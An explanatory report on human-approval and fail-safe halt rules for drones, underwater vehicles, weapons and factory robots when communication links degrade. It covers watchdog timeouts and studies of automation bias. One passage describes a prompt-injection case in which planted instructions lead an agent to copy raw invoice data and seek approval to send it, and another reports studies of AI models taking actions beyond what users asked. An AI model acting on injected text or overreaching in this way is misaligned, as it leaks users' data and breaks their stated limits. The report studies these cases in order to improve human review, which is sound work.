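# Human Approval and Fail-Safe Halt Rules for Autonomous Systems under Degraded Communication

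## Approval rules, halt rules and the communication link

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some part of a task without a person steering each step. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, many factory robots and certain weapons. People still supervise most of them, often remotely over a radio or network connection. Designers and regulators commonly give such a machine two kinds of rule before it starts work. An approval rule blocks certain actions until a person approves them. A halt rule puts the machine into a chosen safe condition when something goes wrong, and a common trigger is loss of the connection.

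If a drone loses its mobile-phone connection while lowering a parcel on a winch line, nobody can tell it what to do, so the response to a problem such as a stuck winch has to be planned before the flight. *Link Loss (LTE)*, a page by Lamprecht from a draft operating manual for such a drone, sets out one procedure. The onboard software waits 45 seconds for the connection to return, then checks the winch. If the winch is locked, the drone flies home. If not, the software allows another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, commands the winch to wind in, and waits 30 seconds more. If the winch is still unlocked after these 105 seconds, the software commands it to let the line run out, presumably to free the drone if the line has caught on something, and the drone flies home.

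### The two rules

An approval rule, fixed before operation, allows a named class of actions only after an authorised person has agreed. On this drone the action is lowering the parcel. Another page of the manual, Lamprecht's *Delivery*, requires the remote pilot to confirm on the video feed that no person, car, animal, tree, pool or building lies within 16 feet of the delivery point, and to check that the battery holds more than half its charge. The drone keeps the parcel up until the pilot has made these checks and pressed a button marked "Start Delivery". Approval rules are meant for consequential actions, those that would cause serious or hard-to-undo harm if they were wrong, such as lowering a box from 80 feet or more into somebody's garden. Small course corrections do not need approval, and a pilot who had to approve every one would soon stop reading the requests.

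A halt rule, fixed before operation, sends the system to a specified safe state when a specified condition occurs. The safe state is the one the designers chose as least dangerous when normal operation cannot continue. Reaching it does not always mean stopping immediately. A drone that shut down in flight would fall, so its safe state is on the ground at its base, and it has to fly there.

An approval rule holds back one action while everything else keeps running. A drone waiting for its pilot's decision, for example, continues to hover and use up its battery. A halt rule ends or changes the whole operation. An approval rule needs a working channel because the approval has to reach the machine, whereas a halt rule only needs the machine to detect that messages have stopped coming. The machine can do this alone, usually with a timer called a watchdog.

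Both rules apply when the pilot's control station goes offline while the drone is on its way out. Lamprecht's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Connectivity* covers this case (RPIC stands for remote pilot in command). The drone holds above the delivery point, since nobody at the station can press the button, until a low battery triggers a separate halt rule. The pilot has 45 seconds to restore the station before using a tablet to order the drone home. If the station fails on the return leg, the drone completes its flight and lands.

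### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers usually describe human control by the person's place in a loop, the cycle in which a controller observes, decides, acts and observes again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives a typical set of definitions. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which the paper recommends when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person receives status reports and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial instruction. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applies the same scheme to arms and specifies that an operator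 on the loop can override the weapon, so it acts without waiting for consent unless the operator vetoes the action.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists what a supervisor on the loop must have: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls. A distant supervisor depends on the link for nearly all of this. It carries information about the situation to the supervisor and the veto back to the machine, and its speed determines how much time is left to intervene. If the link is lost, the supervisor can no longer supervise, and the machine is acting with a human out of the loop even though its software has not changed.

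When the link fails, an in-the-loop system asks for approval, gets no reply and, unless its designers chose another default, does not act, so a delivery drone would keep its parcel. In an on-the-loop system, by contrast, silence normally means that the supervisor has no objection, so the system needs a halt rule to distinguish a failed link from a supervisor who is content. Without one, it becomes an out-of-the-loop system every time the radio fails. Human Rights Watch makes a related point about weak supervision in general, counting a weapon as fully autonomous if oversight is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

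*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a person as in, on or next to a loop tells a reader little about who controls what. It distinguishes a control loop, which lets a person change the machine's behaviour, from an information loop, which only keeps the person aware of it. Somebody watching live video without a working command channel has only an information loop.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop terms for weapons because they imply continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on such weapons, gives the case of a missile fired where communications are jammed or absent. A commander has authorised force, an operator launches the missile, and it then finds its own target with nobody able to call it back. Horowitz counts this as human judgement, but under Human Rights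 Watch's definitions the same missile would probably count as out of the loop. They differ on whether agreement given before the machine has found its target is agreement to the strike that follows. Such agreement, when given for a bounded set of targets, places, times or tasks, is advance approval, and it is attractive where links are bad.

The criticism is fair in that the loop terms describe the quality of control poorly, but they do specify what the machine does when no message comes, which matters a great deal here. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) fills part of the gap by distinguishing direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is the trust one can have in the system's performance. When the link is lost, people lose direct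 control and must rely on the rules and testing they put in earlier.

### How a link degrades

The link here is the two-way communication channel between a system and the people who supervise it. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, describes an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that returns the status of its systems, and treats the failure of either one as a lost link. Communication can degrade without both directions failing at once.

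| Condition of the link | What goes wrong | Rule under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: messages arrive whole but late | The operator agrees to a scene that has already changed; a veto lands after the act | Approval rule |
| Low bandwidth: only small messages get through | A "yes" fits through the channel, but the video needed to judge the case does not | Approval rule |
| Gaps: the link drops and comes back | The machine has to distinguish a pause from a real loss | Halt rule |
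| One-way loss: only the uplink or only the downlink works | The operator can watch without commanding, or command without seeing | Both |
| Total loss | No approval or veto can arrive, and everything rests on the preset response | Halt rule, chiefly |
| Messages that cannot be trusted | A forged approval releases an action; a forged sign of life keeps the halt rule from firing | Both |

Low bandwidth may never trigger the halt rule, because a message confirming that the link is alive takes only a few bytes. The machine can keep receiving these messages while the pilot looks at a frozen picture, so the pilot has to notice the problem. One-way loss can also go undetected. A drone whose downlink has failed cannot detect the failure from its own transmitter, which keeps sending as before. The ground station has to send back acknowledgements, and the drone has to be designed to detect when they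 stop arriving.

Because communication links have gaps, designers must choose how long a drone waits before reacting to lost contact. If the wait is too short, the drone returns with its parcel whenever a building briefly blocks the signal. If it is too long, the drone travels far with nobody in charge. At 68 knots, the maximum cruise speed of Wing's delivery drone, an aircraft covers about 1.6 kilometres in 45 seconds. The right wait also depends on which part of the link has failed. In the drone that Lamprecht describes, the autopilot turns back after only five seconds of silence from a companion computer on the same aircraft, compared with the 45 seconds allowed for the outside server. Mobile networks often drop out and recover, but there are far fewer harmless reasons for two computers in the same airframe to lose contact.

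In the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the flight manual for Wing's drone to define when the link has degraded so far that active remote control is no longer ensured. The drone may not take off with a link worse than the stated minimum. This limit prevents some flights with a poor link, but it does not address a link that fails in the air.

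### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-secure

Three engineering terms describe how a design behaves when part of it breaks.

In a fail-safe design, a failure leads to the safe state. The usual example is the air brake on a train. Pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or a carriage breaks away, the pressure drops and the brakes come on without anyone having to detect the fault or send a command.

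A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced functions. An airliner that steers by computer cannot safely stop in flight, so it carries spare flight computers. If one fails, another takes over and the aircraft continues to a runway.

A fail-secure design keeps something protected when the system fails. A bank vault door, for example, stays locked in a power cut. The lock on a fire exit should release instead, because the danger there is to the people inside. These two aims can conflict, as when a clerk is shut in a vault, and the designer has to decide whether the door should put the contents or the person first.

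An approval rule that treats silence as refusal works like the vault door, because it blocks the consequential action until the right person approves it. A halt rule is meant to be fail-safe, but it often needs fail-operational parts. The train reaches its safe state by losing energy, whereas the drone has to keep its motors, navigation and battery working after a failure for the whole flight home.

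Without those parts, the designer may fall back on an unsafe stop. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines cars that a person drives remotely over a radio link. Such a car may have no automation that can drive it, so it may be unable to continue when the connection drops. The simplest response is to brake immediately, but the paper argues that this is unsafe. Braking can leave a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic, even though the same response makes a train fail-safe.

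### Writing the rule before the event

People write halt rules in advance, and when a rule applies they cannot reach the machine to correct the rule or make an exception. Approval rules have a similar problem, because people must list the consequential actions in advance, and the machine is not required to request approval for one they left out.

The FAA's criteria for Wing require this arrangement. If the command link fails, the drone must "automatically and immediately execute a safe predetermined flight, loiter, landing, or termination", and the company must specify the chosen action in the flight manual. One pilot may fly up to 20 of these drones at once, so a failure at the control station could leave 20 aircraft following preset instructions simultaneously. The criteria apply only to this drone model. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the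 general US rule for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to make applicants describe every action the drone would take, in order, after a guidance failure or an intrusion, until no options remained. The FAA replied that its shorter requirement already met the concern, and left the detail to the methods companies use to show compliance. The union's request is appealing, and the stuck winch is an example of a problem that a careful author can foresee. But each added branch needs testing, and even a longer list eventually runs out of instructions.

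Some operators fix the kind of response but leave part of the choice to the machine. Wing's drones can return to base or make a slow, controlled landing. *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, published by Wing, says they are designed to aim for places less likely to have people or traffic, such as trees or fields. Amazon leaves more of the choice to its Prime Air drones. A cell tower outage may trigger what the company calls a Safe Contingent Landing, in which the drone scans the ground with cameras and radar and looks for another spot nearby if the planned one is blocked. This lets the drone avoid obstacles that no planner could have known about, such as a parked car, but it makes a bystander's safety depend on perception software whose output a pilot may be unable to check at the time.

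## Which actions need human approval, and what silence means

An approval rule has more parts than a halt rule, which can consist of one condition and one response. Approval is of little use unless everyone knows what it covers, what the person saw before giving it, and when it expires. Suppose an underwater vehicle with a camera, sonar and a cutting arm clears abandoned fishing nets from a wreck. It exchanges messages with a ship above by sound, since radio hardly travels through sea water, and the link is slow and often drops. Swimming around the wreck does little harm, but cutting is consequential because the rope under the blade may be holding up a scientific instrument.

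### The parts of an approval rule

The rule for the cutting arm needs six entries. The table gives a plausible version of each and a failure that leaving it out would cause.

| Part of the rule | Entry for the net-clearing vehicle | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class of action | Cutting any rope, net or cable | Under a rule that mentions only nets, the vehicle cuts an instrument's mooring rope without sending a request |
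| Who may approve | The dive supervisor, who has the chart of moorings in use | A deckhand minding the screen answers yes |
| What the approver must see | A current picture with a scale, the position, and any charted moorings nearby | The supervisor approves "Cut line 14?" and line 14 is a power cable |
| Time and place | 20 minutes, within 10 metres of the marked point | The vehicle uses a morning approval on a different rope in the afternoon |
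| What cancels it | A diver in the water, tension on the rope, or the supervisor's withdrawal | A diver goes down while the approval still stands |
| Default on silence | Do not cut; back away and repeat the request when contact returns | A timeout that a programmer wrote for another purpose lets the arm proceed |

It is hard to define which actions should need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which deals with software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they do if wrong. Some actions are then forbidden, low-risk ones go ahead, and a person decides on the rest. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent with a written rule that an action needs approval if it is irreversible, potentially harmful or potentially impactful. Typing sensitive information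 needs approval, but an ordinary search query does not. A language model applies the rule and is instructed to require approval when unsure.

Requiring approval for too many kinds of action can lead users to stop checking any of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

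The information shown to the approver also needs care, because a request can be accurate in every detail and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

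They propose showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action taken from a trusted record, and a statement of the combined consequence with links to the evidence. The approval covers only that exact action, so changing the file or recipient after the review requires another check. For the underwater vehicle, this would mean approving a cut through one particular rope at one position. A general "yes" to line 14 would not be enough, because the software might renumber the lines after its next sonar sweep.

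### From "if the person agrees" to "unless the person objects"

Engineers have long dealt with the default on silence, though usually under another name. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. The last column below adds what each level implies when the link is dead.

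| Level | Division of work | On a dead link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for execution | No action |
| 2 | The computer lists options | No action |
| 3 | The computer lists options and suggests one | No action |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | No action |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | No action |
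| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The computer acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then reports | The computer acts; the report is lost |
| 8 | As level 7, but it reports only on request | The computer acts; no request arrives |
| 9 | As level 7, but the program determines whether to report | The computer acts; any report is lost |
| 10 | The program determines whether to do the job and whether to report | The computer acts if its program says so |

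On a good link, an attentive supervisor gets the same result from level 5 (human in the loop) and level 6 (human on the loop). The only difference is that level 5 requires a keypress to approve an action, while level 6 requires one to veto it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) also find mathematically that some systems of the two kinds give the operator an equal share in the outcome. But their model leaves out time, so it does not cover late or missing messages.

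A rough calculation shows how quickly the results of the two levels diverge as the link degrades. Suppose the vehicle proposes 1,000 cuts, of which 100 are wrong, and the supervisor catches 80 of the wrong ones and approves the rest. On a perfect link, both levels produce 900 right cuts and 20 wrong ones. If only half of the exchanges get through, level 5 produces 450 right cuts and 10 wrong ones, while level 6 produces 900 right and 60 wrong. On a dead link, level 5 produces no cuts, while level 6 makes all 1,000, including the 100 wrong ones.

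A supervisor may not respond because the link is broken, because they are asleep, or because they are busy with other requests, as happened at a robotaxi company when many cars asked for help at once. The machine usually cannot tell these cases apart, so the same default has to cover them all.

Shneiderman (2020) criticises the ten levels for using a single scale, on which more automation has to mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. The underwater vehicle partly supports this, since it can steer, map and recognise nets without help while every cut stays at level 5, and the supervisor loses little by it. But someone still has to choose between level 5 and level 6 for each action the vehicle might take when the link is down.

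### When acting on silence is worth the risk

On the half-working link, level 6 produced 450 more correct cuts than level 5, but also 50 more wrong ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong cut does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The general rule has the same form. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit if it is right. Acting without approval has positive expected value only if

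(1 − q)B > qH,

which is the same as requiring q to be smaller than B/(B + H). Say a right cut saves $2,000 in divers' time and a wrong one destroys a mooring worth $50,000. The break-even value of q is 2,000/52,000, or about 3.8%. If q is 3%, the expected gain from cutting is $1,940 and the expected loss $1,500, so the vehicle comes out $440 ahead. If q is 5%, the figures are $1,900 and $2,500, and it should hold back.

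This comparison assigns refusal a value of zero, which is often too low. A vehicle that waits can still cut when the link returns, but it cannot rejoin a rope it has cut by mistake. With q at 3%, waiting for a supervisor who spots 80% of wrong cuts has an expected value of $1,640, before subtracting the cost of the delay. Cutting without waiting has an expected value of $440, so it is the better choice only if the delay costs more than $1,200. Irreversible harm both makes H large, because nobody can limit the damage afterwards, and makes waiting more valuable, because waiting keeps both choices open.

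Holding back can also do more harm than acting. If the net has trapped a diver, the designers have to count the harm of waiting as a reason against treating silence as refusal.

Uncertainty about q is not in itself a reason to refuse, since the expected value depends only on the average value of q. But the estimate of q is likely to be too low in exactly the cases where no answer comes. For example, engine noise from an arriving boat can drown out the acoustic link just when the boat makes cutting dangerous. The machine's own confidence is also a poor guide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence in an enemy truck when it is facing cardboard cut-outs. An adversary can exploit the difference between how well an image fits the model, which is what the figure measures, and how likely the truck is to be real.

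Testing is of limited help when the harm is great. After n trials without an error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To justify blind cutting around the $50,000 mooring, the operator would need about 80 error-free trials under realistic conditions. If the rope might instead be a $2 million cable, the break-even value of q falls to 0.1% and the number of trials rises to about 3,000. Few operators will have that many, so refusing such actions is a sensible default.

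### Approval given in advance

If silence counts as refusal, the vehicle sits idle whenever the link is down, which under water could be most of the day. To avoid this, the supervisor can approve certain cuts before the dive, much as armed forces select a target before launching a missile.

Devitt proposes a formal version for military systems, called the "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would prepare the military directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would simulate operations, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. Once signed, the directive would govern the machine for a specified period out of contact.

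Devitt lists nine indicative contents:

1. a description of the machine
2. the conditions in which it may operate
3. the authorised missions and their limits
4. legal obligations
5. the commander's goals and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for what
7. safety procedures
8. recovery of a damaged machine
9. records for later review

The examples range from robots that search tunnels for trapped miners to torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Devitt argues only that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, without claiming that any particular weapon is justified. Of the six parts of an approval rule, the list covers the class of action and responsibility well. It has no separate entry for facts that cancel the approval, which often decide hard cases, although these could go under safety procedures.

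A directive is safer if it limits each approval to a specific object within a specific area and requires the vehicle to stop if either is uncertain. Suppose a supervisor approves cutting a net at a marked point, and a current then carries the net 40 metres along the wreck. An approval for the place alone would let the vehicle cut whatever has drifted in, while one for the net alone would let it follow the net into an area that nobody checked.

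It is harder to handle facts that change after the link drops. Suppose a research boat ties up to one of the approved ropes, and the supervisor learns of it by radio but cannot tell the vehicle. A cancelling condition works here only if the vehicle can detect it, for instance by sensing tension on the rope. Changes it cannot detect require an expiry time, which the designers can estimate. If such a change happens on average once in ten hours and the vehicle's sensors catch four out of five, undetected changes occur at a rate of 0.02 per hour. The chance of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.02t), which is 2% after one hour and 11% after six. With the 3.8% break-even from the mooring example, even an approval that was certainly right when the supervisor gave it should lapse after about two hours.

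An approval may expire in the middle of a cut. Stopping halfway leaves a frayed rope that may break later under load, while finishing means acting without approval. The directive can prevent most such cases by setting a latest start time. If a cut takes four minutes and the approval ends at 14:00, the latest start might be 13:55. The directive should also state whether the vehicle may finish a cut that overruns.

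Whether this amounts to human control is disputed. On one view, a commander controls what follows if he or she meets Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, which are that people decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their intention. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, sets a stricter standard. The highest level of control in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* requires full awareness of the target area at the time of the specific attack, and the ability to react to any change since the planning. A commander who is out of contact cannot meet that standard, even with a good plan.

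The next assumption is that people can meet the conditions ahead of time, perhaps better than in the moment. This has some merit, since a supervisor at a desk with charts and colleagues is likely to judge a rope better than one with a blurred picture and 20 seconds to object. The objection is that people are bad at predicting what will happen, and Devitt concedes much of this. Medical research has largely failed to link advance care directives to better outcomes, because decisions near the end of life shift quickly as a patient's condition changes.

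People may also be unwilling to decide in advance what a machine may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. One group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. If the link is down, the machine can't get an answer, so an "ask" rule leaves it to follow its default for silence. The participants were ordinary users who spent a few minutes on the task, so a trained commander might well be more decisive.

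A further premise is that the machine will stay within what the person approved. Devitt points out that a machine, unlike a human subordinate, cannot change its mind about the agreement. But it can misidentify an object and break the agreement without any sign that it has done so. For example, a vehicle that mistakes a mooring rope for part of a net will cut the rope while following its directive exactly.

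The argument's conclusion is that the resulting action belongs to the person who approved it. That may hold for responsibility, since we blame people for the foreseeable results of orders they gave earlier. But responsibility is a weaker claim than control, which also includes the power to stop the action. Consistent with this distinction, Devitt prefers "command" to "control" for what the commander keeps. Advance approval gives a person control over the limits of an action. It gives more control over the action itself when the facts change slowly and the machine can reliably detect the changes that matter.

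### Whether approvers judge or click through

Both kinds of approval assume that the approver exercises judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Several recent experiments measure how often people approve things they should have refused.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated software agent. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

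| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, that display did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the consequence gave no advantage when the breach depended on a chain of several steps, as each display led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

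Decision times matter when communication links are poor. Reviewers with the best display typically took twice as long to decide as those with the short description. Under a level 6 rule with a 20-second window for objections, the better-informed reviewers would usually still be reading when the machine acted.

In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome, and without it the figure is about 32%. The group with standing rules blocked less overreach overall, and approved 66.8% of such actions when their "ask" rules sent them back for a decision. The two approval rates are only roughly comparable, because the standing-rules group saw only the actions they had not already allowed or forbidden.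 Still, a person had clicked to approve 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in that group, so asking more often would not have prevented those 133.

Effort also seems to affect whether people correct an AI system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra work. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. The paper also finds the evidence on time pressure mixed, so giving people longer to decide may not solve the problem.

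Training and a stake in the result seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Each person made an initial identification of a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The study also tested for the opposite error, in which an approver trusts a machine too little and rejects sound advice. The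 cadets answered a 12-minute survey for a small course credit, so their results are weak evidence of how an officer would perform after dozens of requests on a night shift.

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures something different, namely how much of the outcome comes from the person at all. Let Y be the machine's classification, "cut" or "leave", and Z what the system finally does. The human share is

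Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Here H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and no longer for harm. H(Z|Y) is how unpredictable the outcome remains to someone who knows the machine's classification. The human share is 0 if the classification fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of it. If the machine recommends cutting half the time and the supervisor overrules one recommendation in 20, equally often in each direction, the share is 29%. It falls to 8% if the supervisor overrules one in 100.

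Applying the formula to a dead link also shows what the model misses by ignoring time. A level 6 system does what the machine's classification dictates, so the human share is 0. A level 5 system never acts, so the outcome has no variation to divide between human and machine.

For a rational operator, the human share depends largely on how well each party distinguishes real targets from false ones, which Douer and Meyer express as a sensitivity score. When the machine's score is more than double the person's, the predicted human share falls below 20%, even though the person makes the final decision in every case. A poor link reduces the share further, because a frozen or blurred picture lowers the remote supervisor's score but not the machine's.

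People do not always behave as the model predicts. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as factory inspectors. The students used the length of a rectangle to judge whether each item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. Each student judged 100 items with an accurate machine and 100 with a less accurate one. When the task was easy and the machine was less accurate, the model predicted a human share of 87% and the measured share was 85%. When the task was hard and the machine was accurate, the model predicted 12% but the measured share was 46%, and those students would have scored better by following the light.

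This is the reverse of clicking through, and it shows a weakness in using the measure to test for meaningful control. A supervisor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. Influence over the outcome is worth having only if the person knows something the machine does not, so Douer and Meyer recommend involving people where they have independent information or are better at selecting actions. The supervisor on the ship adds little by looking at the vehicle's own camera picture a few seconds late. There is a much better reason to ask if the supervisor has the chart of moorings in use and the vehicle does not.

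## Detecting a lost link and stopping industrial robots

A machine can only infer that its link is lost when an expected message does not arrive, and the silence is the same whether a radio has broken, a computer has crashed or the network is busy. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, trace a well-known limit of computing to this ambiguity. If messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement.

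Every halt rule for a lost link therefore contains a time limit, after which the machine treats silence as a failure. Factory robots are the simplest example of how engineers choose the limit and what happens when it runs out, because most of them stand in one place behind guards and stopping usually makes them safer.

### From heartbeat to restart

Suppose a robot arm lifts 10 kg castings from a conveyor into a milling machine. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, guards the opening in the fence. A safety controller elsewhere in the plant monitors the curtain and signals over Wi-Fi whether the arm may move.

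The controller sends the arm a heartbeat signal every 50 milliseconds (ms). A watchdog timer in the arm resets each time a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches 200 ms, it trips and the arm's own safety circuit stops the motors.

The arm stays still when the heartbeats return, because somebody may have walked in to clear a jam while the link was down. An operator has to check the cell, acknowledge the fault and start the arm again, so the halt ends only with human approval. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution*, a guide to a protocol for factory safety messages, says that a safety function is usually not allowed to return to normal operation without human action.

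Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, point out two weaknesses in a watchdog that restarts on every arrival. If one heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the count for the next one starts early, and an ordinary delay can then trip the watchdog. If the last heartbeat before a crash is slow, the count starts late and detection takes longer. They instead set each deadline relative to when the sender was due to transmit. With heartbeats 50 ms apart and a deadline 150 ms after each sending time, the arm detects a crash within 200 ms, however slow the last heartbeat was. This method requires synchronised clocks at the two ends, or a good estimate of when each heartbeat should arrive.

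The simple watchdog can also miss a delay that grows slowly. If every heartbeat takes 1 ms longer to arrive than the one before, the gaps between arrivals stay close to 50 ms and the watchdog never trips. After ten minutes the arm is moving on permission that is about 12 seconds old. Safety protocols deal with this by having the receiver acknowledge each message, so a timer can cover the whole round trip.

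### Choosing the time limit

The arm faces the same trade-off as the delivery drone: a shorter wait means more false stops. Suppose the controller sends a heartbeat every T seconds, the network loses each one independently with probability p, and n misses in a row trip the watchdog. A false stop begins with one heartbeat that arrives, followed by n that do not, and the probability of that sequence is (1 − p)pⁿ. A new sequence can begin 1/T times per second, so false stops come at a rate of about

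(1 − p)pⁿ / T.

With T at 50 ms, this gives the following results.

| Heartbeats lost | Misses that cause a stop | Longest detection time | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 200 ms | 58 days |
| 10% | 4 | 200 ms | 9 minutes |
| 10% | 8 | 400 ms | 64 days |
| 1% | 8 | 400 ms | 16 million years |

If each restart takes five minutes, an arm that stops every nine minutes is idle about 35% of the time. Even if each arm has a false stop only once every 58 days, a plant with 20 such arms would have one about every three days.

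Allowing eight misses solves this problem but takes up floor space. ISO 13855 is the international standard on how far a safeguard must stand from the hazard behind it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

S is the required distance, and K is a person's approach speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is now the overall response time instead of the heartbeat interval. The last two terms are allowances, for example for an arm reaching past the safeguard.

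Suppose the link fails just before someone walks through the light curtain. The robot needs up to 200 ms to detect the silence and, say, 300 ms to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in those 500 ms. With eight misses, the total is 700 ms and the distance is 1.12 metres, before any allowances. The designer has to assume that the two events can coincide, even though the curtain's signal would arrive much sooner on a healthy link. The calculation is harder for a mobile robot because the hazard moves too. The changes listed in the new edition of the standard, BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), include a dynamic separation distance for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction.

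Some factory equipment uses much shorter limits. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes handheld control panels that send a sign of life every 4 to 8 ms. If none arrives within the watchdog interval, which is typically below 30 ms and for some applications below 10 ms, an emergency stop follows. A person walks only 5 centimetres in 30 ms. But with messages 8 ms apart, three lost in a row are enough to trigger a stop, and at 1% loss the formula gives a false stop every 2.2 hours. Such a panel therefore needs a far better link than the casting robot does.

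A limit that adapts to the network does not avoid the choice. Wang and colleagues compared 13 detection methods, many of which adjust their deadlines to recent delays, on PlanetLab, a research network of ordinary computers. No method was best in every case. When detection could take up to 500 ms, a method called 2W, which keeps both a short and a long history of delays, was best in 12 of 16 combinations of conditions and accuracy measures. Under stricter limits, the best method depended much more on the conditions. At the casting robot, a person can walk 0.8 metres in 500 ms, before the arm begins to slow down. An adaptive limit also needs a fixed maximum, because the light curtain cannot move farther from the robot when the network slows.

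Some of the 13 methods produce a rising level of suspicion, and the application sets the level at which it reacts. With such a method, a robot could slow down after two missed heartbeats and stop after four. Many short interruptions would then slow the robot slightly instead of forcing a restart, and an arm that is already moving slowly needs less time to stop.

How a detector's accuracy is measured also matters. Chen and colleagues describe two detectors that are each right 75% of the time, although one makes four times as many mistakes and corrects each one sooner. The two may be equally good for a computer that checks the detector occasionally, but the one that makes more mistakes is worse for the robot because each mistake stops it until an operator comes.

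### When losses come in bursts

The table's figure of 16 million years is suspect because it depends on each loss being independent of the last, and radio losses often are not. For example, a forklift parked in front of an antenna blocks every heartbeat until it leaves.

If the overall loss rate p stays at 1% but each lost heartbeat is followed by another loss with probability r, false stops occur at a rate of p(1 − r)rⁿ⁻¹/T. When r is 50%, four misses in a row occur every 80 seconds on average, compared with every 58 days when losses are independent. Requiring eight misses in a row before stopping lengthens the interval to only 21 minutes.

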